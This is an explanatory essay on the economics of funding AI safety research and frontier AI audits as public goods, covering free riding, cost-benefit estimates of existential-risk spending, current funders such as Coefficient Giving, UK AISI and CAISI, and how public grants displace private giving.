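# Funding AI safety research and audits as public goods

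## What makes safety research and audits public goods

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of ends nobody intended. One branch, alignment research, seeks to make a system act as its makers and users want. Another builds evaluation infrastructure, meaning the shared tests, standards, computing power and trained staff used to measure what AI systems do. Audits are a newer addition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a review in which a third party with deep access to non-public information checks a leading developer's safety and security claims and compares its practices with relevant standards. The paper uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

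Safety research and audits cost money, and most of the people they protect pay nothing towards them. Economists study such goods using the theory of public goods, and proposals to fund AI safety by donation, tax, vote or levy all rely on it. The theory fits some kinds of safety work much better than others, so any argument about who should pay has to start by identifying which kinds it fits.

### Two tests

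Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who have not paid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson defined non-rival goods in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the test of exclusion in 1959. Food is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A film in a cinema is excludable but not rival until the seats run out, so economists call it a club good. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool good, which is rival but not excludable, because every catch leaves fewer and nobody can fence them off. Only goods that are neither rival nor excludable, such as national defence, are public goods in the strict sense, and whether a government supplies them has little to do with the definition.

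Few things meet the strict standard for a public good, which the economist James Buchanan calls highly restrictive in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. Goods also change type over time. Analogue radio was a public good because nobody could easily stop a household from tuning in, but digital technology changed that. Law can also make a good private, as it does with land, where courts enforce the owner's right to keep people off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that public funding can make a good public, since nobody tries to invent ways of charging for something the government already provides. Whether people can be kept from using safety work often depends only on a decision about whether to publish it.

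### Methods, test suites and reports

| Product of safety work | Does use by one leave less for others? | Can the holder keep non-payers out? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method, published | No | No | Public good |
| Alignment method, unpublished | No | Yes, while the secret lasts | Club good with one member |
| Shared test suite, open to all | Not the files, but its power to measure can wear out | No | Public good with a common-pool weakness |
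| Audit report seen only by the developer | Not the report, but the auditor's hours are rival | Yes | Close to a private service |
| Published audit | No | No | Public good |

Ideas are non-rival, whether or not anyone publishes them, because one firm's use of an idea takes nothing from another's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is in the open literature. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes it as still central to frontier systems after extensive refinement by the firms that use it. If its inventors had kept the method secret, it would still have been non-rival, but they could have sold access to it or used it alone. Secrets of this sort tend to leak. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, observe that advances in interpretability (the study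 of what goes on inside a model) may stay restricted for a while and still eventually influence practice across the field.

A safety method produces both knowledge and a lower chance of accidents. Even a developer that keeps the method secret cannot easily exclude others from the second benefit. For example, if a firm uses a private technique to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, hospitals that have never heard of the technique become a little safer. An unpublished method is therefore a club good as knowledge, but its effects are close to a public good. Secrecy still deprives the public of the further protection it would have had if other developers had used the method too.

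Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs to safety research and audits, namely computing power, research funding and specialised talent, are both rival and excludable. An engineer who spends the year on one firm's models is not available to anyone else. The argument for collective funding therefore depends on what these people produce and who can use it, and it gets weaker if the public pays for the salaries and computers but the findings are not released.

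Test suites are harder to classify as public goods. Anyone can copy the files without using them up, but a test is valid only if the systems being tested were not trained on its answers. Brundage and colleagues list contamination, the presence of test material in training data, among the weaknesses of benchmarks. A developer that trains on an open suite, even by accident, spoils the measurement for everyone who relies on it, much as overfishing spoils a fishery. The suite's custodian can protect the measurement by withholding the questions and running the tests itself, but this makes the suite a club good whose results outsiders have to take on trust.

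### Why audits are mixed

An audit report contains information about one firm, and who can read it determines what type of good it is. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a redacted version. This would make the report a "partial" public good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Mancur Olson's example of a parade. People in the tall buildings along the route watch for free, while others buy tickets for the stands.

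An audited developer mostly gets reassurance. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to catch problems before they cause costly incidents, win over hesitant business and government customers, supply evidence in court and give the firm an edge in procurement. A firm can put a money value on each of these benefits and buy them for itself, as it buys legal advice.

People outside the audited company also want the information. A hundred companies thinking of building on the same model can rely on one shared assessment instead of each making its own, and sharing it with one more company costs the auditor nothing. Insurers get data to price policies; some now exclude AI-related harms because they cannot judge the risk. Investors learn which firms' safety claims are accurate. Rivals also benefit, because an auditor who has worked inside several companies can pass on the precautions that work.

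Much of this is a forecast. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some stake in demand for audits. The firmer evidence comes from pre-release tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers then fixed. The fixes benefited users whether or not they saw a report, so a confidential audit can also have public effects if the developer acts on it.

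A developer deciding alone will pay for the reassurance an audit gives its customers but ignore the value of the audit's information to everyone else. Even if the auditor has no conflict of interest, the developer has reason to buy an audit only thorough enough to satisfy its customers and to keep unfavorable findings private.

Audits could instead be funded by their readers, as credit ratings once were. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking Committee in 2009 that "investor pays" was the original model for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. According to Demos, photocopiers then made it increasingly easy for investors to get ratings without paying. Slides from a Competition Policy International webinar say that agencies switched to charging bond issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s because they feared photocopying. Demos adds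 that regulators had made ratings so important to the securities industry that agencies could turn to issuers for their fees. Photocopying had also turned ratings from a club good into something close to a public good. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find in a theoretical model that payment by investors is efficient if it can overcome free riding (enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it), but otherwise leads to undersupply. A published AI audit is open to free riding from the start, because anyone can forward the file.

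### The efficient budget and free riding

A buyer of a private good can find the right quantity alone by buying until the next unit is worth no more than its price. A unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its value is the sum of its benefits to each person. The marginal benefit of a good is what one more unit is worth, in money, to a person or group. Samuelson's condition is that the supply of a public good is efficient when everyone's marginal benefits add up to the cost of one more unit.

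In a simple example, five equal-sized groups of taxpayers, A to E, all benefit from a yearly safety research budget of G million dollars. Each group values the budget at a·ln(G) million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the group cares. The illustrative values of a are 70 for A, 60 for B, 30 for C, and 20 each for D and E. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns because each doubling of the budget is worth the same amount to a group, so each further million is worth less than the one before.

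Under this formula, one more million dollars of research is worth a/G million to a group. The five groups together value it at (70 + 60 + 30 + 20 + 20)/G million, or 200/G million. Since it costs one million, the Samuelson condition holds when 200/G = 1, which is at a budget of 200 million dollars a year.

If each group considers only its own benefit, Group A gives until another $1 million of funding is worth exactly $1 million to A alone. That happens when 70/G = 1, at a budget of $70 million. At that budget, another $1 million would be worth only 60/70 of that amount to Group B, or about $857,000, so B gives nothing. The remaining groups value the research less than B does, so they give nothing either. Funding therefore stops at $70 million, when $200 million would have been efficient.

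| Group | a | Worth of one more million at a budget of 70 ($ million) | Worth of one more million at a budget of 200 ($ million) | Voluntary gift ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All five | 200 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 70 |

At a budget of $70 million, another million would bring the five groups $2.86 million in combined benefits, yet no group spends it. Raising the budget to $200 million would cost another $130 million and bring benefits of about $210 million, so voluntary funding forgoes about $80 million a year in net benefits. It would not make sense for Group A to close the gap alone, because A would receive only about $73 million of those benefits. A contribution from B would not close it either. If B gave $10 million, A would give only $60 million,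 since that would bring the total to A's preferred budget of $70 million.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Varian derives it in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for computer systems whose reliability depends on the sum of several people's efforts. Whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, everyone else free rides, and the total effort is always too small. He adds that the party that cares most may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply, in which case the wrong party ends up doing it. This seems apt for AI, where a charitable foundation may care more about a model's safety than the developer does, while the developer could do the same work for less because it already has the model and its engineers.

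The example overstates voluntary giving because it treats each group as a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume on two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they share. They can agree because each sees that the project collapses if he fails in his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to lay the whole burden on the others. If every group in the example were split into a thousand people with equal shares of its valuation, even the keenest of them would stop giving once the whole budget reached $70,000. An economics course handout, *Examples of public goods decision processes, given logarithmic valuation* (2011), shows algebraically that uncoordinated giving stops where the keenest person's marginal benefit equals the cost, and that the shortfall can be very large when there are many people. However,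 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experiments challenge the standard analysis to some extent, so the zeros in the table are best read as predictions that assume pure self-interest.

The five groups at least get some research. When a good must be provided in full or not at all, free riding can mean that nobody provides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and the station costs 150. Together they would gain 50, but either would lose 50 by buying it alone, and each does best if the other pays. If a developer and its customers were in the same position, an audit that cost 150 and was worth 200 to them together would not take place.

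Treating a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions suits research, where findings accumulate, better than it suits safe conduct across an industry. Varian also describes a weakest-link case, where a system is only as reliable as its least careful contributor. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the level for everyone. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that selective participation in audits would leave the public exposed to the industry's weakest links. If they are right, spending more on audits of willing firms would do little about the risk from firms that refuse them.

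### Safety work that firms buy anyway

Some safety work needs no collective funding because it makes the product better. Trout gives the example of hallucination, where language models present invented claims as fact. Unreliable answers slow the adoption of AI in settings such as core banking, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a large competitive advantage, and Trout assumes that firms already spend heavily on it. More generally, he argues that fierce competition should lead firms to spend considerable sums on preventing frequent accidents that annoy or harm paying customers. A developer's own marginal benefit from this kind of work is already close to the total for everyone, so a subsidy would mostly pay for research that would have happened anyway.

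Trout thinks this does not hold for rare catastrophes, because precautions against an event that may never happen do not reliably win customers, and young companies under pressure to grow have little time for them. His evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. He cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research also included biased AI decisions, the total was about the same but fewer people chose "much more", which he reads as a sign that catastrophic risk is the neglected part. However, an opinion survey cannot measure the size of a shortfall, and Trout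 works for a company that insures against AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance.

He also distinguishes incremental from exploratory research. Marginal improvements to an established technique pay off for the firm that makes them. Rethinking how to build AI systems so that they are safe by design is expensive at the start, may fail, and if it succeeds will help competitors who paid nothing. This is the usual argument for public research grants, and exploratory research is the part of safety research that best fits the definition of a public good.

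Trout treats an industry's reputation as a public good among its firms, an intermediate case between one firm's product and everyone's safety. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and began policing one another's standards, with considerable success. AI developers might one day pay for shared safety work for the same reason. But firms that share a reputation can also benefit from keeping problems quiet. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plants sued the manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and the two settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners. An industry that pays to protect its reputation will want accidents to be rare, but it may also want audits to stay confidential.

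The hardest objection to answer is that some safety work also makes AI systems more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this safety-capability entanglement, a term that also covers safety measures that need advanced capabilities to work. Sharing such work widely conflicts with limiting the spread of capabilities that have risky military or security uses. This conflict is sharpest between rival countries. Blomquist and colleagues maintain that safety itself remains a public good even when a particular tool for achieving it is not.

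Even if that is so, it does not settle what a given project is worth, because nobody can opt out of a public good and some people may regard this one as a harm. The example could include a sixth group that believes the research speeds up dangerous systems and so has an a of −50. The sum of the marginal benefits would then fall from 200/G to 150/G and the efficient budget from 200 million to 150 million, even though the first five groups value the research as before. If the sixth group's a were −200, the sum would be zero and no positive budget would meet the condition.

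## How much safety work is worth paying for

A safety budget meets the Samuelson condition when one more dollar buys one dollar's worth of protection for everyone combined. Applying this condition requires putting a money value on avoiding a disaster that has never happened, then estimating how much a dollar reduces the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), does both, with good evidence for the value of avoiding the disaster but almost none for how much spending reduces the risk.

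### The value of avoiding a 1 per cent risk

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-a-thousand risk, that value is $10 million. American government agencies use about that figure when they assess safety rules. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). For 340 million Americans the total is $34 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations.

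Jones considers 1 per cent a conservative figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though these are opinions about something nobody has observed. He also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that this response was the right size.

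Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that the value of a statistical life is the right measure for extinction. Agencies developed it for things like car and aircraft safety, where the country that pays gets most of the benefit. She looks instead at what the United States has spent on deflecting asteroids, which also threaten everyone. By her rough calculation, that spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark over a ten-year horizon. The lower figure may mean that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they are poor at judging small probabilities. If the second explanation is right, the asteroid budget reflects a mistake and is no reason to lower the value of a life. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's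 Limited Role* that governments would spend much more on preventing catastrophes if they applied standard cost-benefit analysis consistently, even without appealing to the far future.

### Why $100,000 is a ceiling

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. People should pay at most $50,000 for a programme that removes only half of it. Even a programme that worked perfectly would leave nobody better off if it cost the full $100,000. The efficient budget is lower because the last part of a risk is usually the most expensive to remove.

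A result from information security suggests how much lower. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss and is often far smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. Applied to Jones's figure, it would cap spending at about $37,000 a person.

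Turning the ceiling into a budget requires an elasticity, the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is constant and small, the best total budget is roughly the ceiling multiplied by the elasticity. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible lower bound, meaning that 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. That gives a budget of $1,000 a person, or $100 a year for ten years. Across the United States, this is $34 billion a year, about 0.1 per cent of GDP. An elasticity of 0.001 would reduce the budget to a tenth of that.

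Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. In the version revised in April 2026, the share is at least 10 per cent even if the chance of immediate extinction is only 1 per cent, with a further 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later. They compare this with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and call the underinvestment "colossal". But their estimate is a ceiling on spending rather than a budget, because it assumes complete safety, which no available safety work offers. They also warn that their model uses people's attitude to uneven consumption over time as a stand-in for their attitude to extinction, and the two may differ.

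### Jones's full model

Jones's main estimate uses a more detailed model of what spending achieves. Jones assumes that a single catastrophe may occur at the end of a ten-year period, with a probability of 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what remained of that part. After spending X years' worth of GDP, the risk in per cent is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^X.

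Jones then calculates the yearly share of GDP at which the value of a further cut in risk equals the value of the consumption people give up for it. His baseline result is 15.8 per cent. The table shows this and some of his variations, each of which changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP each year (%) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
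| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones repeated these results in an interview with Gilson (2026), where he put the minimum at 1 per cent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

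The baseline budget cannot be the best one, however, because it costs about four times what its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cost is higher than even the value of removing the whole risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, his baseline assumptions imply that the best budget is zero, since even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Of the variations in the table, only the one that counts a future generation still justifies any spending, at a little under 3 per cent of GDP a year. The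 simulations use the same equation, so their percentages are probably too high as well.

The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of the first few billion dollars, so it does not show that safety work is a poor use of money. In Jones's detailed model, those dollars achieve very little, because removing a quarter of the total risk takes a whole year's output of the American economy. A constant elasticity of 0.01 makes early spending far more productive and supports a budget of $34 billion a year with the costs counted in full.

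### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how much safety work is worth paying for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the most detailed recent attempt to estimate it, models a single AI company dividing its computing power between building more capable systems, doing safety research and serving paying customers. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. Gan moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, so that the findings can protect against later dangers. In the model, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have had, or about two months' worth, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower.

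On these figures, two months of one company's services would remove between a third and nearly half of the risk, a far better return than Jones assumes. But Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments. The model takes its starting risk and much of its timing from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. How fast safety research reduces danger is also an input to the model.

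A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a regulator who wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long development is delayed, but does not know how productive safety research is. To stay under the ceiling, researchers must build up enough safety knowledge before the permitted delay runs out. The regulator can therefore guarantee both only if the productivity of safety research is certain to exceed some minimum. Better evidence about that productivity also lowers the cost to customers. This seems a good reason to spend some of the early money on testing which safety methods work, even for someone who doubts that most of them do.

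Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, concede that technical work may not solve the main problems in time. They still favour much more of it, because researchers have done comparatively little on many of these problems, so the easier discoveries may remain. That is plausible, but researchers can also neglect a problem because it is too hard for anyone to know where to start.

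The claim that safety is underfunded by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) rests on the same unknown. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) divides Jones's recommended budgets by global safety spending in 2024, just over $100 million, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. If Jones's budgets are too high, so are these multiples. The multiple is about 340 with an elasticity of 0.01, and 34 with an elasticity of 0.001. Spending of $100 million a year would be enough only if doubling it cut the risk by about one part in 50,000 or less. A large shortfall is therefore likely if money helps even slightly, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as three orders of magnitude.

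### Limits on using the money

Even if $34 billion a year were the right budget, the field could not spend it well next year. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum model of donations, sets a funding target of $6.84 billion for 2028, about 31 times the $0.22 billion of 2025. It estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year, mainly because there are too few suitable people. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent by 2032, and the field could absorb the full yearly target only from 2033. These projections rest on assumed growth rates, but the shortage is easy to believe. If a budget grows much faster than the number of competent researchers, the extra money will mostly raise salaries or fund weaker projects.

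The usual reply is that donors can spread their grants over time, or pay to train researchers and build institutions. This works if there is time, but if the danger arrives within five years, money held until 2033 will come too late. Donors can partly get around the shortage of researchers by paying for computing power, which some safety research needs in large amounts, but people still have to design the experiments and judge the results.

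Another objection is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure, and was not ranking causes for donors.

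The $10 million is the most a government should pay to save a life, while the actual cost depends on how much risk each dollar removes. At present spending levels, a 1 per cent risk and an elasticity of 0.01 imply a cost of about $29,000 per expected American life saved. Counting all eight billion people, the cost is about $1,250 per life, which is less than global health charities need to save one. With an elasticity of 0.001, it would be $12,500, and the charities would save lives for less. The cost per life also rises as the safety budget grows, so a donor might sensibly fund the first safety projects and then give the rest to global health.

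### Fixed shares for safety

Several groups avoid these calculations by asking for a fixed share of spending, and the best-known figure is a third. In October 2023, Mukherjee reported in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* that Hinton and other prominent researchers wanted companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for as much as one dollar on safety for every dollar on everything else, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety*. In a joint statement published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Chinese and Western scientists also ask developers for a third, and ask governments to fund academic and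 non-profit research in at least the same proportion.

Bengio and colleagues describe the one-third share as comparable to funding for AI capabilities. They justify it by the scale of the danger and by an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. These are reasons to spend more, but not to choose a third over a fifth or a half. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superhuman systems, over four years.

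A fixed share applies to every competitor alike, and it grows with the industry without anyone having to agree on the probability of extinction. But it also grows when the extra safety work achieves nothing, and it gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary product research as safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, tries to address both problems. Companies would start by devoting about 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research and would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this allowance to make its models more capable would bear the whole cost but share the gains with its rivals. Regulators would raise the minimum to perhaps 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing more safety than capability.

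The 5 per cent is low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it. IFP, a think tank, prefers to move resources into safety or into wider use of existing AI only when automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. That avoids paying for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but it leaves less time to train researchers once the threshold is crossed. Because the return on safety spending is so uncertain, starting small and expanding if the evidence supports it looks easier to defend than spending a third from the outset or nothing until the threshold is crossed.

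## Who pays now, and why voluntary funding falls short

AI developers, philanthropists and governments all pay for some safety work. Most of the sums they publish are pledges, budget requests or multi-year commitments, so adding them up would overstate what researchers can spend in a year. No reliable total exists for money actually spent.

### What each group pays

Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and recruitment for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, after committing $352 million in August. Some of these commitments cover several years, including a three-year, $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI.

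Impatient_Longtermist's total for worldwide safety spending in 2024 is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. The gap between committing and spending may explain this. The two figures may also be based on different definitions of safety work.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, worth up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does mathematical and experimental alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power the researchers need. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

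The UK AI Security Institute leads a smaller programme, the Alignment Project, which pools public, corporate and charitable money. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft as pledges. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also back the programme. OpenAI reported its share as $7.5 million. At that exchange rate, the whole programme is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. The first round drew more than 800 applications and made 60 awards.

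The institute mainly tests advanced models. In its October 2026 Budget, the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The article doesn't give a period for this sum, so it can't be compared with a yearly budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put the institute's funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which implies a rough figure of a little under $60 million a year for the institute.

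CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a baseline of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a White House request to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about $115 million. A separate House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure.

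Developers' own safety teams may be the largest source of funding, but their spending is the hardest to measure. Much of their work also improves the product, so a company can book the engineers' salaries as either safety or product development. Gifts in kind are also hard to value. OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. A credit costs the company only the computing power used, which may be worth much less than the credit's face value.

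| Funding | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | $351 million | Committed, partly for later years |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million | $108 million base, $52 million conditional |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | Over £27 million | Pledges and contributions; 60 grants awarded |
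| UK AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Budget announcement, period unclear |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million to $11 million | Yearly funding |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | Request, not law as of June 2026 |
| Developers' own safety teams | No reliable total | Mixed with product work |

### Why a model provider may spend too little

Trout expected competition to make firms spend heavily on preventing common accidents that annoy their customers. That argument is weaker when the public blames a different firm from the one that trained the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The language model lowers each agency's costs, but the agency loses reputation or pays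 a penalty if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they all compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the remaining errors are, and N is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β measures how easily the model learns. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of errors, and if β is 0.5, halving that cost takes four times as much data.

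The provider's training adds to N for every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency. The provider's work is therefore non-rival among the agencies, and the provider can get paid for it only through the access fee. But the provider has to invest before it negotiates the fee, and the agencies keep part of the gain.

Suppose further training would cost the provider $6 million and save the agencies $10 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the saving, it collects $5 million and loses $1 million. It therefore does not invest, although doing so would make the provider and agencies $4 million better off in total. The agencies' customers may also gain from lower prices, but the provider cannot charge them.

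Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest for this reason, whether the benchmark is the industry's combined profit or a wider measure that includes consumers. Competition, by contrast, generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. Its spending is not necessarily too high for the public.

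The model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. It counts harm only if a business ends up paying for it, so it omits the losses of a hospital that suffers a cyberattack and never recovers them from anyone. The provider can thus have too little reason to invest in safety even when harm to outsiders is left out, and the shortfall is probably larger for catastrophes. The result comes from a theoretical model with one provider and no data on actual spending. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

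### When one gift displaces another

Philanthropy and government grants could fill the gap that developers leave, but a new gift does not always raise the total by its full amount. In the five-group example, Group A gave less as soon as B gave something. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a more general result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). They assumed that donors care only about the total supply of a public good and what they have left for themselves. Moving wealth between existing donors then changes neither the total nor what each donor has left, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. Economists call this the neutrality result.

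For example, suppose two foundations have $150 million each, and each gives to safety research until the field's total budget equals what the foundation has left for other causes. They give $50 million each, so the total is $100 million and each has $100 million left. If $30 million moves from one foundation to the other before they give, the poorer one gives $20 million and the richer one $80 million. The total is still $100 million, and each foundation has $100 million left.

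The same reasoning applies to taxes. If the government takes $10 million from each foundation and spends the $20 million on safety research, each foundation cuts its gift to $40 million. The government now funds part of the research, but total funding is unchanged.

Neutrality fails if the government taxes people who were giving nothing. If the $20 million comes from other taxpayers, the two foundations cut their gifts to about $43.3 million each and the total budget rises to about $106.7 million, so two-thirds of the public money displaces private gifts. Neutrality also fails if the tax is larger than the gifts. A tax of $60 million on each foundation would end their giving but raise the total budget to $120 million. Public funding is therefore most likely to increase the total if it is large or comes from people who would not otherwise pay.

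Donors may also enjoy the act of giving, a motive James Andreoni called "warm glow" in work published in 1989 and 1990. A donor who wants to help personally does not see a government grant as a perfect substitute for their own gift, so they cut their giving by less than a dollar for each dollar of public money. The same motive can keep small donors giving when their contribution hardly changes the total.

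Warm glow seems to describe someone who gives $50 to a local charity better than it describes a professional grantmaker. Coefficient Giving says it aims for progress on important and neglected problems and puts impact ahead of moving money. A funder that takes this seriously should leave a field when others have covered it, which makes displacement more likely in AI safety than in charities with many small donors. The funder could still use the money for biosecurity or global health, but safety research would gain less than the announcements suggest.

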